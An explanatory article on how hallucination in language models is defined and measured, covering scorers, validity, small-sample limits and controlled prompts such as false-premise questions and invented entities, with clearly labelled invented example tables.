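# Measuring hallucination in language models with automated scoring and small samples

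## What a small hallucination test consists of

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Much of what it writes is accurate, but in the same fluent tone it will also cite a journal article that doesn't exist or give the wrong year for an election. Researchers call this hallucination. The term covers output that is false and output that isn't supported by the source it should be based on, such as a summary with a detail absent from the original document. Studies differ on whether the model must also sound confident. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error.

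To find out how often a model hallucinates, somebody has to test it, and many of the tests are small. A researcher writes a few dozen prompts (a prompt is the text a person sends to the model), collects the answers, lets a program score them and reports a rate for each kind of error. Whatever its size, such a test is a chain of six parts, and a weakness in any one of them carries through to the end. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three chatbots for medical references, and their study shows the whole chain:

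1. A definition of the error. Seifi and Seyfi counted a reference as hallucinated if anything in it was wrong, down to a mistyped page number.
2. Prompts. They chose ten topics in neurocritical care and asked for exactly ten recent peer-reviewed references on each, from the model's memory alone.
3. Model outputs. The three models produced 300 references.
4. Scoring. Two specialists checked every reference against PubMed and other databases and graded it from 0 (accurate) to 3 (completely fabricated).
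5. A rate. Of the 300 references, 165 contained an error, or 55%.
6. A claim. Seifi and Seyfi concluded that clinicians should verify such references before using them, and that DeepSeek-V3, at 23%, hallucinated less than GPT-5.3 (69%) or Grok-4 (73%).

The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as a hallucination. If only completely fabricated references count, the total falls from 165 to 85 and the rate from 55% to 28%, even though the models and their answers are the same.

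### True to the world, or true to the source

Factuality is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a source given to the model. An answer can have either without the other, so being false and being unsupported by the source are separate faults.

*A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news item about Taylor Swift that misnames her album *1989* as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful to the item but factually wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of the opposite. The supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text.

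A test has to fix in advance what the answer must agree with. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call that a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues also ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that comparing results across benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) partly compares their definitions of hallucination.

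Another pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, causes more confusion because researchers use it in different ways. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied it to one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. It defined an intrinsic hallucination as one that misuses material in the document, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that adds material not found there. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for London mayor and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A summary that called Khan a "former London mayor" was intrinsically hallucinated, since it combined a person and an office from the article in a way the article did not support. A summary that dated the election to 2016 was extrinsically hallucinated, because the article gave no year. That year was correct, but Maynez and colleagues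 found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the two types differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the source dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. By these definitions the remark about Khan is arguably extrinsic, since the article never says that he had not been mayor.

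*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) draws the line differently again, reserving "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's training data and "intrinsic" for output inconsistent with the input. The correct but unsupported "2016" would then presumably not be extrinsic, and might well be intrinsic. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the confusion and adopts yet another definition, in which an intrinsic hallucination is an error of interpretation or reasoning within the task. Readers therefore need a paper's own definition to interpret the rate of "intrinsic hallucination" it reports.

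### The scorer and its errors

Seifi and Seyfi used two experts to check outputs for hallucinations. Many other tests use a scorer, which is any automatic procedure that labels an output as hallucinated or not. The simplest scorers use string matching to look for the expected answer from an answer key in the model's output. The most complex scorers are themselves language models, known as LLM judges. Lee and colleagues gave their judge a prompt, a response and a description of the error, and had it return a number from 0 to 100.

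Some scorers follow elaborate fixed rules. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, sent the same 80 prompts to 79 models and scored the answers with a program instead of an LLM judge. The program computes quantities such as the share of citations that do not match the evidence, or the share of a proposed solution's tools that the prompt did not make available, and combines them with a preset formula.

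Every scorer misses some hallucinations and flags some sound answers. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinations that the scorer flags. If 100 answers contain a hallucination and the scorer flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of sound answers that the scorer passes. If it passes 90 of 100 sound answers, its specificity is 90%, and the other ten are wrongly counted as hallucinations. Neither figure is very informative alone, because a scorer that flags every answer has 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity. With estimates of both, a researcher can correct a reported hallucination rate for the scorer's mistakes.

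Reliability is how consistently a result repeats when the run, the scorer or the annotator changes. Seifi and Seyfi's two raters gave the same grade to 286 of the 300 references, which is very good agreement. But agreement between raters is only one part of reliability, and even a perfectly repeatable scorer does not make up for a limited set of prompts. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the scoring rules are deterministic, so the same answer always receives the same score, but the reliability coefficient for 80 prompts was 0.57 for ranking models and 0.25 for their absolute scores, where 1 would be perfect.

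Validity is how far a measurement supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A result can be reliable and still invalid, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) found in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. Their test had 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnosis. They collected answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and from human experts, then ran both sets through an automatic scorer that produced twelve measures per answer, including a total hallucination score. On the medical questions, the board-certified physician scored considerably worse than the language model.

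The scorer produced this absurd ranking because it counted factual claims and looked for references to evidence. The physician made many claims (a density of 14.93, against 4.97 for the model) but cited nothing, as is normal when doctors talk to patients. When pressed for a source, the physician said "med school". Norman and colleagues concluded that the metrics were measuring a style of talking. Running the scorer again would presumably have produced the same ranking.

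### Why the tests are small

These tests are small partly because people write the prompts by hand, and each prompt has to provoke a particular error. For *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) wrote 15 prompts for each of three supposed types of hallucination in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Some prompts gave the model almost no context ("It is"), some were ambiguous ("She picked up the bat and"), and others combined technical terms that had almost certainly never appeared together in GPT-2's training data.

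Labels cost more than prompts. Norman and colleagues report that medical, legal or scientific consultants charge several hundred dollars an hour. Maynez and colleagues used only 500 of the 11,334 articles in their test set because human judgment of the full set was too expensive. With five summaries per article and three annotators per summary, that still required 7,500 judgments. An automatic scorer removes most of this cost from the test itself, but somebody still has to check the scorer. Tang and colleagues used only 80 prompts, but they had two annotators rate 6,640 outputs to check the scoring.

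A researcher who wants a separate rate for each kind of error has to divide the prompts among those categories, and taxonomies (schemes that sort hallucinations into named categories) can be long. The one that Tang and colleagues use has ten kinds of hallucination. Dividing a sample by model and topic also leaves few items in each group. Seifi and Seyfi's 300 references include only ten for a single model on a single topic.

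Hallucination tests don't have to be small. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, built a set of 3,000 questions in four equal categories: entities that do not exist, events after the model's training data ends, obscure facts, and values missing from a supplied document. Each category has 750 questions, fifty times as many as Korun had.

### Four kinds of claim

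Researchers draw four kinds of conclusion from tests like these, and the four need very different amounts of evidence.

The most modest claim a small test can support is that a failure exists. Lee and colleagues used one language model to rewrite prompts until another model hallucinated. Of the 219 rewritten prompts that passed checks for being answerable and true to their source, 89 still led the model to make unsupported claims. A handful of such cases would have been enough to show that the failure can happen, if the labels were right.

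Showing how common a failure is is much harder than showing that it occurs. Lee and colleagues state that their scores describe failures observed under their search, not prevalence in ordinary use. That is surely correct, because they searched for prompts that break the model. Seifi and Seyfi do report a prevalence, but it applies only to references requested from memory on ten topics in one medical specialty, with web search switched off.

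Comparative claims rank one model, or one category of error, as worse than another. Seifi and Seyfi found a wide gap between DeepSeek-V3 and the other two models in their study. Their ranking of medical topics is much less reliable, and they advise caution about it. Small counts also produce zeros, which are easy to overinterpret. The forensic study *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death* counts six types of hallucination in five models, and it found no cases in any of them of one type, in which the model abandons its assigned role.

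The most ambitious claim is that the taxonomy's categories are distinct kinds of failure. Korun tested this by measuring the numerical representations inside GPT-2. Responses to the unfamiliar technical prompts differed from the rest on one measure in up to 18 of 20 repeated runs. Responses to the vague prompts and the ambiguous prompts differed from each other in at most three runs on any measure. Korun concludes from this that the two types do not differ in a model of that size. That may be right, but Korun also reports that 15 prompts per group were too few to detect a moderate effect reliably, so a slight difference between the two types would look much the same as none.

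### An invented test of 60 prompts

The following example and its numbers are invented. A researcher writes 60 prompts, 15 in each of four categories, sends each prompt once to a single language model, and scores the answers with an automatic scorer. One category is false-premise questions, which assume something untrue, such as "Why did Norway leave the European Union?" (Norway never joined).

| Category | Prompts | Answers flagged |
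|---|---|---|
| False-premise questions | 15 | 9 |
| Requests for sources on an obscure topic | 15 | 6 |
| Ordinary factual questions | 15 | 3 |
| Summaries of a supplied text | 15 | 0 |
| All categories | 60 | 18 |

The table is not enough to establish that the model hallucinates 30% of the time, that it is worst at false premises, that it never hallucinates when it summarizes, or that there are four kinds of hallucination, each with a different rate.

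The counts alone don't establish any part of that reading. The 18 are answers that the scorer flagged, and nobody has yet determined how many of them are hallucinations or how many hallucinations the scorer missed. The zero is especially suspicious. If the scorer checks answers against a list of known facts, it could pass a summary that contradicts the supplied text, so the zero might result from the scorer's failure to detect such errors.

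The 30% also depends on the researcher's decision to write equal numbers of each kind of prompt. With more false-premise questions and fewer summaries, the same model would very likely have had a higher total. It is also unclear what the total measures, because the summaries test faithfulness and the ordinary questions test factuality.

False premises rank above requests for sources by three answers. Confidence intervals, which give the range of true rates compatible with a count, are the usual way to assess whether that order would hold with another 15 prompts of each kind, written by someone else. They can't show whether the categories are distinct. The researcher built the four groups from different prompts, so we would expect different counts even if a single tendency, such as a reluctance to leave any request unanswered, lay behind all 18.

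## What a hallucination score counts

When a researcher reports that a model hallucinated on 18 of 60 prompts, readers want to learn about the model, not just those 60 replies. How well the number supports conclusions about the model is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or a tendency to hallucinate. A measurement has construct validity to the extent that it reflects the construct and not something else. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates the idea with mathematics, where users care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about its score on any one benchmark.

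### The parts of construct validity

A test has content validity if its tasks represent all the important aspects of the construct. A score based on requests for medical references covers invented citations but not unfaithful summaries. The scorer can narrow the coverage further. Some scorers run the same question several times and flag a reply when the answers conflict. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a scorer misses an error the model makes every time. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In the study by Tang and colleagues, differences between prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variance in scores, and differences between models for only 0.41%.

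Automatic hallucination metrics often lack convergent validity, which is agreement between different measurements of the same construct. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found mostly weak correlations among these metrics. On one group of datasets, the consistency score from the UniEval metric had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's judgments.

Discriminant validity is the reverse requirement, that a measurement should correlate less strongly with measurements of other things, such as answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports length-based patterns of hallucination that recur across datasets, so a detector could score reasonably well partly by distinguishing long answers from short ones.

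A hallucination score may also reflect the format of the test. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for concepts such as reasoning, refusal and bias, and checked which benchmarks ranked the models alike. Two benchmarks that both used an LLM judge tended to produce similar rankings. Once they accounted for that, a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings (the coefficients were 0.526 for the shared judge format and −0.058 for the shared concept). If the same is true of hallucination tests, a model's rank on a test scored by an LLM judge may partly reflect how well its style suits LLM judges.

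A score has predictive validity if it forecasts what happens outside the test. For a hallucination rate, that could mean the errors people encounter in ordinary use, or the errors they notice. Müller and colleagues collected 386 user ratings of chatbot reliability from 193 participants. Users rated the chatbots lower on verifiable sources and on honest presentation than on factual accuracy. But the study did not establish ground truth for any response, and it is still unknown whether perceived reliability follows measured reliability.

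### Contested definitions

All of these checks need a definition of what the benchmark measures, and many benchmarks lack a settled one. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 59% of the benchmarks left their concept contested or undefined. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only a very large error would mean that these statistical methods were common.

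Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-based papers published from 2021 to 2025 at ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP, the main conferences in machine learning and language processing. Of these papers, 40% count any factual error, however hesitant the model sounds, while 35% count only errors that are confident or plausible. Another 21% count output that is unfaithful to a supplied document, and 4% count output that contradicts itself.

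Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The respondents answered before seeing the taxonomy that Kim and colleagues propose, so it can't have influenced their answers.

Still, the 23 votes are weaker support for a confidence condition than they seem. "Uncertainty" in the survey covered both doubts a model expresses in words and statistical estimates that detectors compute from its probabilities. A researcher may well think that low probability is a poor proxy for hallucination and still want to count a hedged falsehood as one.

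### Sorting wrong answers by asking again

Kim and colleagues define hallucination as confident incorrectness, where "confident" means only that the reply does not explicitly express uncertainty. When a model gets a question wrong, they ask it again in many ways. They use up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, several differently worded instructions, and five decoding settings, which control how much randomness enters the model's choice of words. The question then receives one of three labels:

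- Semantic illusion, if at least one version of the question produces the correct answer.
- Expressed uncertainty, if no version produces the correct answer but the model says at least once that it is unsure.
- Confabulation, if every reply is wrong and none expresses doubt.

Semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, but expressed uncertainty does not. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a psychology experiment in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Similarly, a model that produces a semantic illusion has the fact but fails to apply it, and better wording of the prompt might be enough to fix the error. In a confabulation, the fact is presumably missing or out of reach, so the model needs outside information.

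Kim and colleagues tried this on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with trivia questions the models had to answer from memory. They labelled the wrong answers in two rounds. In the first round, all three instructions only asked for an answer. The second round added a fourth, which told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. With ten paraphrases per question, the shares of the three labels were as follows.

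| Label | Three instructions | With "I don't know" added |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

One added sentence removed almost nine-tenths of the confabulations. The share of wrong answers that count as hallucinations fell from 0.98 to 0.68.

The shift is so large because each label applies to a question, not to a single reply. One admission of doubt among the re-askings removes a question from the confabulation group. Suppose a model gives a confident wrong date, repeats it for 29 paraphrases and says "I don't know" to the last. The question is labelled expressed uncertainty, although a user who asked once would have received a confident falsehood. The formal rule can also count a question as a hallucination when the model never asserted anything false. If the model declines to answer at first and then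 gets a paraphrase right, the question is labelled a semantic illusion, which is a type of hallucination under the rule.

This matters for one of Kim and colleagues' main findings. They tested seven uncertainty-based detectors. With the added instruction, the detectors gave questions labelled as expressed uncertainty a mean hallucination score of 0.57, compared with 0.42 for each of the other two groups. Kim and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly catch something other than hallucination.

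But the detectors received only the original question, and nearly all the questions in the expressed-uncertainty group had counted as confabulations before the fourth instruction was added. Under the rule, the model's replies to those original questions must have been confident and wrong. A detector that flags such a reply seems to be applying the definition correctly. The first round showed a similar pattern, with a mean score of 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, but that group made up only 2% of the labels.

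### An upper bound, and ten paraphrases

Calling an error a confabulation implies that no rewording of the question would have produced the right answer, but nobody can try every rewording. If a later paraphrase produces the right answer, the error becomes a semantic illusion. It can't change back, because later wrong answers don't cancel a correct one. The confabulation rate can therefore only stay the same or fall as each question is re-asked more times, so Kim and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the share of errors in which the knowledge is inaccessible.

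The bound holds only if a correct answer always shows that the model had the knowledge. That is doubtful for questions with few plausible answers. If a model gives two countries similar probability, thirty paraphrases and some randomness will eventually produce the right one by luck, and the question will count as a semantic illusion even though the model lacked the knowledge.

In practice the labels change little after about ten paraphrases, and simple arithmetic helps to explain why. The typical semantic illusion came out right on 17% of the 30 paraphrases for Gemma and 13% for Llama, or about five and four paraphrases respectively. If a researcher picks ten of the thirty at random, the chance of missing all five correct ones is

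(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ≈ 0.11.

The chance of missing all four is about 0.18, so ten paraphrases catch most of the semantic illusions that thirty would. Kim and colleagues found that the labels from ten agreed well with those from the full set (a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Across decoding settings, Llama repeated the exact text of its answer only 34% of the time, but the label stayed the same 85% of the time.

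The scores are stable partly because the ten paraphrases come from the same thirty, so agreement has to become perfect as the sample grows towards thirty. That stability doesn't show what would happen with a hundred paraphrases, or with thirty written by someone else.

### The charge of circularity

The main evidence that semantic illusions and confabulations differ is that existing methods correct semantic illusions far more often. In the first round of labelling, the uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. One could object that confabulations are hard to fix by definition, because they are the errors that survived every rewording.

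Kim and colleagues answer that they used the paraphrases only to assign the labels. The methods received the original question, without the paraphrases or the labels. The gap also appears for methods that do no paraphrasing and instead change how the model selects words or that read its internal states.

This answer rules out a leak of information from the labels to the methods, but it doesn't address selection. A method that only rephrased the question and asked it again would succeed on a typical semantic illusion 13% to 17% of the time, because that is how often the model answered such questions correctly during labelling. It would succeed on confabulations 0% of the time, because the labelling removed every question that the model ever answered correctly. A method that corrected nothing would therefore show a gap of 13 to 17 percentage points between the two groups.

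The observed gap is about 26 points, so selection alone could account for half of it or more. The comparison is rough because it uses a median for all semantic illusions and a mean for the detected ones, but it suggests that the circularity charge is partly right.

Methods that supply facts from an outside source provide better evidence. They corrected roughly 20% of confabulations, while the other kinds of method stayed near zero. The definition doesn't require this result, which fits the idea that the models lacked the facts. Even these methods did better on semantic illusions, but some of those corrections would be expected anyway because the model sometimes answers such questions correctly without help. A fairer test would assign the labels using one set of paraphrases, then use a new set to compare each method with simply asking again.

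### Whether confidence belongs in the definition

Kim and colleagues would count an error as a hallucination only if the model states it confidently, because a confident error gives the reader no reason to check it. A reply such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1887" includes a warning. This is a good reason to report confident and hedged errors separately, but it is less clearly a reason to limit the word "hallucination" to confident ones.

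Liu and colleagues propose a definition of hallucination that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a chosen reference, such as a document, a database or the real world, and a stated rule for settling conflicts between sources. They argue against seeing hallucination as mainly a failure to admit uncertainty, using the example of an AI agent that misses the "Submit" button on a web page. The agent may sensibly say that it doesn't know how to finish the task. This avoids a false statement, but the agent is still wrong about what is on the page and the task still fails.

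The example shows that admitting ignorance does not eliminate hallucination, but it doesn't show that a hedged error is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues do not really treat it as one. They place "X is likely true" outside their framework unless the model attaches a checkable number, such as 70%. For most single replies, then, the two definitions give the same result, counting a flat false statement as a hallucination but not "I don't know."

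Kim and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about how to classify the confident errors of a model that is internally unsure but has learned to sound certain. Kim and colleagues count them as ordinary hallucinations. Liu and colleagues attribute them to bad incentives and reserve "hallucination" for cases in which the model's picture of the world is wrong. However, Liu and colleagues' formal definition is based only on the claims in the output, so it would count both kinds of error. An automatic scorer that sees only the text can't tell the two apart.

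### Counting everything unsupported

Other researchers use much broader definitions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts as hallucination any unfaithful information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable". *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a paper on models that describe images, tells its annotators to mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach. The photograph may well come from Thailand, but the picture doesn't contain enough information to establish that.

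The argument for such a rule is that the model is guessing even when an addition turns out to be true, and readers can't tell which additions are true. The rule also saves annotators from researching every addition, but it counts some true and useful statements as errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It instructs the judge to count contradictions and specific false details, but not vague wrong answers or content whose only fault is that the reference answer lacks it. At the strict extreme, *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) gives a formal definition under which any response outside a set of accepted answers is a hallucination, even if it only rewords an accepted answer.

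This invented example applies each rule to five replies to the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" The only accepted answer is the reference, "1889".

| Reply | Confident error | Contradiction or specific false detail | Unsupported content | Outside the accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1887." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Shortly before the First World War." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm not sure, but maybe 1887." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
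| "1889. Eiffel kept a private apartment at the top." | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I don't know." | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

The apartment existed, so the fourth reply is entirely true. Both rates are 40%, but only one reply counts toward both. Researchers who compared only the rates would miss this difference.

### Scores that belong to a detector and a benchmark

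Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, express this dependence formally. They study detectors, another name for scorers, and argue that a detector has no score of its own. The score belongs to the detector and the benchmark together. In slightly simplified form, the score of detector d on benchmark B is

S(d; B) = the average, over the examples in B, of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ).

Here x is the input to the language model, y is the output being tested, and E is the evidence available for checking it. The detector takes all three as input and outputs a verdict. The function Π converts that verdict into the form the benchmark uses, for example by turning a rating from 0 to 100 into a yes or no. The label ℓ is the benchmark's verdict on the example, and the metric μ measures how well the converted verdict matches ℓ.

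Only d describes the detector. The designers of the benchmark choose nearly everything else, and Belikova and Rykov group their choices under three headings:

- Provenance is how the errors got into the benchmark. They may occur naturally in a model's work, or researchers may provoke them or write them in by hand. Provoked errors over-represent whatever failure the researchers were trying to provoke, which applies to most tests with purpose-written prompts.
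- Typology is the set of labels. A plain yes-or-no label treats a contradiction and an unsupported addition as the same thing.
- Granularity is the unit of judgment, which may be a whole response, a single claim or a span of words. In one example with spans, the same prediction scored anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit and the metric.

The mix of examples in a benchmark can greatly change a detector's score, even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. F1, a common metric, combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations found. In a benchmark of 100 outputs with 10 hallucinations, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 8 hallucinations and wrongly flags 9 sound outputs, for an F1 of 0.59. If 50 of the 100 outputs are hallucinations, the same detector finds 40 and wrongly flags 5 sound outputs, for an F1 of 0.84.

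Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only if all the choices behind them are sufficiently compatible. Similarly, a language model's hallucination rate depends on the prompts and the scorer as well as the model.

### The case for one simple rate

Someone choosing a chatbot mostly wants to know how often it is wrong, and elaborate scoring can add complexity without changing the answer. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of how well language models name an academic paper's authors, calculated the hallucination rate with three formulas. Across 9,108 papers, the three rates correlated at above 0.98. The main finding, that models make fewer errors about highly cited papers, also barely changed. In computer science, the correlation between citations and hallucination was −0.478, −0.476 or −0.471, depending on the formula.

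This is good evidence that the exact formula doesn't matter for that task. It is much weaker evidence about how to define hallucination, because all three formulas compare the authors a model named with the real ones. Authorship is also unusually clear-cut, because every paper has a definite list of authors. The Eiffel Tower replies differ in whether they are hedged, vague or merely unsupported, and no formula can settle whether those traits should count as hallucination.

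The small sample is a stronger reason to report a single rate. Suppose all 18 flagged answers in the invented test of 60 prompts are wrong. If the shares of each error type matched those Kim and colleagues found with the "I don't know" instruction, fewer than one of the 18 would be a confabulation. To identify confabulations, the researcher would have to collect and score at least 180 more replies, ten for each wrong answer. For a test of that size, one rate with an exact definition is probably more useful than three rates, one of which is based on a single question or none.

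## Prompts written to provoke one kind of error

To study one kind of hallucination, researchers write controlled prompts, each meant to provoke that kind of error while its other features stay fixed. Ordinary questions are poorly suited to this because most produce no error, and researchers can't control which kinds of error the rest produce.

### Kinds of controlled prompt

| Kind | Example | Sound reply |
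|---|---|---|
| False premise | "Why did Norway leave the European Union?" | Norway never joined. |
| Invented entity | "What does 'entermolecule chemistry' mean?" | I don't know of any such term. |
| Unanswerable question | A passage about a bridge that gives no cost, and the question "What did the bridge cost?" | The passage doesn't say. |
| Source that conflicts with common knowledge | A passage that dates Google's founding to 2001, and a question about the year the passage gives | 2001 |

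Questions with false premises are easy to write. For example, *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a benchmark of Arabic questions, includes a question about the release date of the iPhone 9, a phone that Apple never made.

Invented entities take more work, because the name has to look real. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, produced 62,411 of them with a program. To invent a scientific term, the program merges pieces of real words ("enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule") and inserts the result into a real term, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". It then discards any name found in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The paper counts every reply that doesn't abstain as a hallucination, so scoring requires no answer key.

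Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of unanswerable question: those that break a formal rule, such as asking for the value of cot(−540°); those whose answer exists but isn't in the supplied text; and those with a false premise. They warn against merging the three because the appropriate reply to each is different.

When a source conflicts with common knowledge, an answer that is true of the world but contradicts the source counts as an error. Belikova and Rykov give the example of FaithEval, a benchmark with passages that contradict themselves, lack the answer or make counterfactual claims.

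A model could get a perfect score on invented entities and unanswerable questions by declining everything, so a test also needs answerable questions. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) uses three kinds of question about recordings: those whose answer the speaker states, those whose answer can be inferred from what the speaker says, and those the recording doesn't settle. Declining either of the first two kinds counts as an over-refusal. Jung and Gonen found that models that often decline questions about invented things also tend to decline more questions about real ones.

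### One matched pair in full

A matched pair is two prompts that differ in one feature. Suppose a researcher asks a model "Has Norway ever been a member of the European Union?" and, in a separate conversation, "Why did Norway leave the European Union?" Both prompts depend on the same fact, but only the second presupposes something false. The model can answer each prompt correctly or incorrectly, so there are four possible results.

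| Neutral question | Loaded question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "No." | "It never joined." | The model has the fact and uses it. |
| "No." | Gives reasons for leaving | The model has the fact but goes along with the premise. |
| "Yes." | Gives reasons for leaving | The model has the fact wrong, whatever the wording. |
| "Yes." | "It never joined." | The model's answers are unstable. |

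A researcher needs the neutral question to tell the second row from the third. With only the loaded question, both would count as false-premise errors, although one is a failure to object and the other is a gap in knowledge.

One question in the pair calls for a yes or no and the other for an explanation, so perhaps the model invents reasons whenever somebody asks "why". A third prompt, "Why has Norway stayed out of the European Union?", has the same form but a true premise. If the model answers it correctly, the word "why" alone doesn't explain the error. Kim and colleagues found that some errors disappear when the question is merely rephrased, so the researcher needs to see the same pattern across many pairs, not just one.

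Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, apply this design to about 13,000 claims. They present each claim to the models in five forms, ordered by how strongly the prompt presupposes the claim: a neutral question, a tentative belief, a firm assumption, a request for an article supporting the claim, and a demand for such an article with citations. The models agreed with false claims more often as the presupposition grew stronger. At the strongest level, even models that reason before answering failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of the false claims.

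Agreement with true claims rose too, which suggests that the wording makes models more agreeable in general and not just worse at spotting falsehoods. But the top two levels of presupposition also change the task, by asking for a persuasive article. Sathyanathan and colleagues checked a sample of 240 failures by hand and found invented evidence in about 12%, almost all of it at those two levels, so the request for an article may account for some of the apparent effect of presupposition.

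Answerable and unanswerable questions are easier to match closely in subjects with formal rules. For example, asking for the square root of −9 instead of 9 changes only the sign, but −9 has no real square root. Du and Hu build pairs like this for mathematics and computer code. For questions about texts, they pair an answerable question with an unanswerable one about the same paragraph, which keeps the topic the same but not the wording. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* also keeps the wording the same in one of its comparisons, which uses the same 214 questions with two versions of the audio.

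### Natural, elicited and synthetic errors

How an error came about limits what it can tell us about ordinary use. Belikova and Rykov distinguish three origins.

Natural errors are those a model makes while doing its intended task. They are the only direct evidence of how often it errs in ordinary use, and only if the prompts resemble what users send. However, researchers can't control them, and a rare kind of error may hardly appear.

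Elicited errors are real mistakes that a model makes under conditions arranged by researchers. Belikova and Rykov call them semi-natural. The PsiloQA benchmark withholds the text a model would need to answer, while HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that are likely to cause errors. Elicited errors can show that a condition leads to a failure and how strong the effect is.

Synthetic errors, such as the false facts that researchers inserted into the texts of FAVA-Bench, are useful for testing a scorer because the researcher knows where the errors are. They can't be used to measure how often models err, because no model made them. Belikova and Rykov also classify FaithEval's altered passages as synthetic errors, although a model that answers wrongly when given such a passage has made its own error.

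Estimating the error rate in ordinary use from an elicited rate requires knowing how often users' questions contain the condition that provokes the error. Suppose a model accepts 60% of false premises and 2% of users' questions contain one. False premises would then cause errors in 0.6 × 0.02 = 1.2% of all questions. If 10% of questions contained one, the figure would be 6%. Small tests with purpose-written prompts measure the 60% but not the 2%. The multiplication also assumes that users' false premises are as hard to notice as the researcher's.

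### Prompts that miss their target

A prompt may not provoke the error it was written for. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 coding prompts, many of which asked for code that uses something nonexistent. Ten of the prompts provoked the intended error in none of the models, while 33 provoked it in at least 16. Neither group helps much to distinguish the models.

How often a prompt provoked an error depended heavily on details that a short category name would hide. When the prompt named an invented package from npm, the main collection of shared JavaScript code, models treated it as real 94% of the time. The rate was 63% for invented Python modules and 33% for Java. It was only 14% when the prompt misspelled the name of a real package. A researcher with 15 prompts about "nonexistent packages" could report almost any of these rates, depending on which programming language they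 chose.

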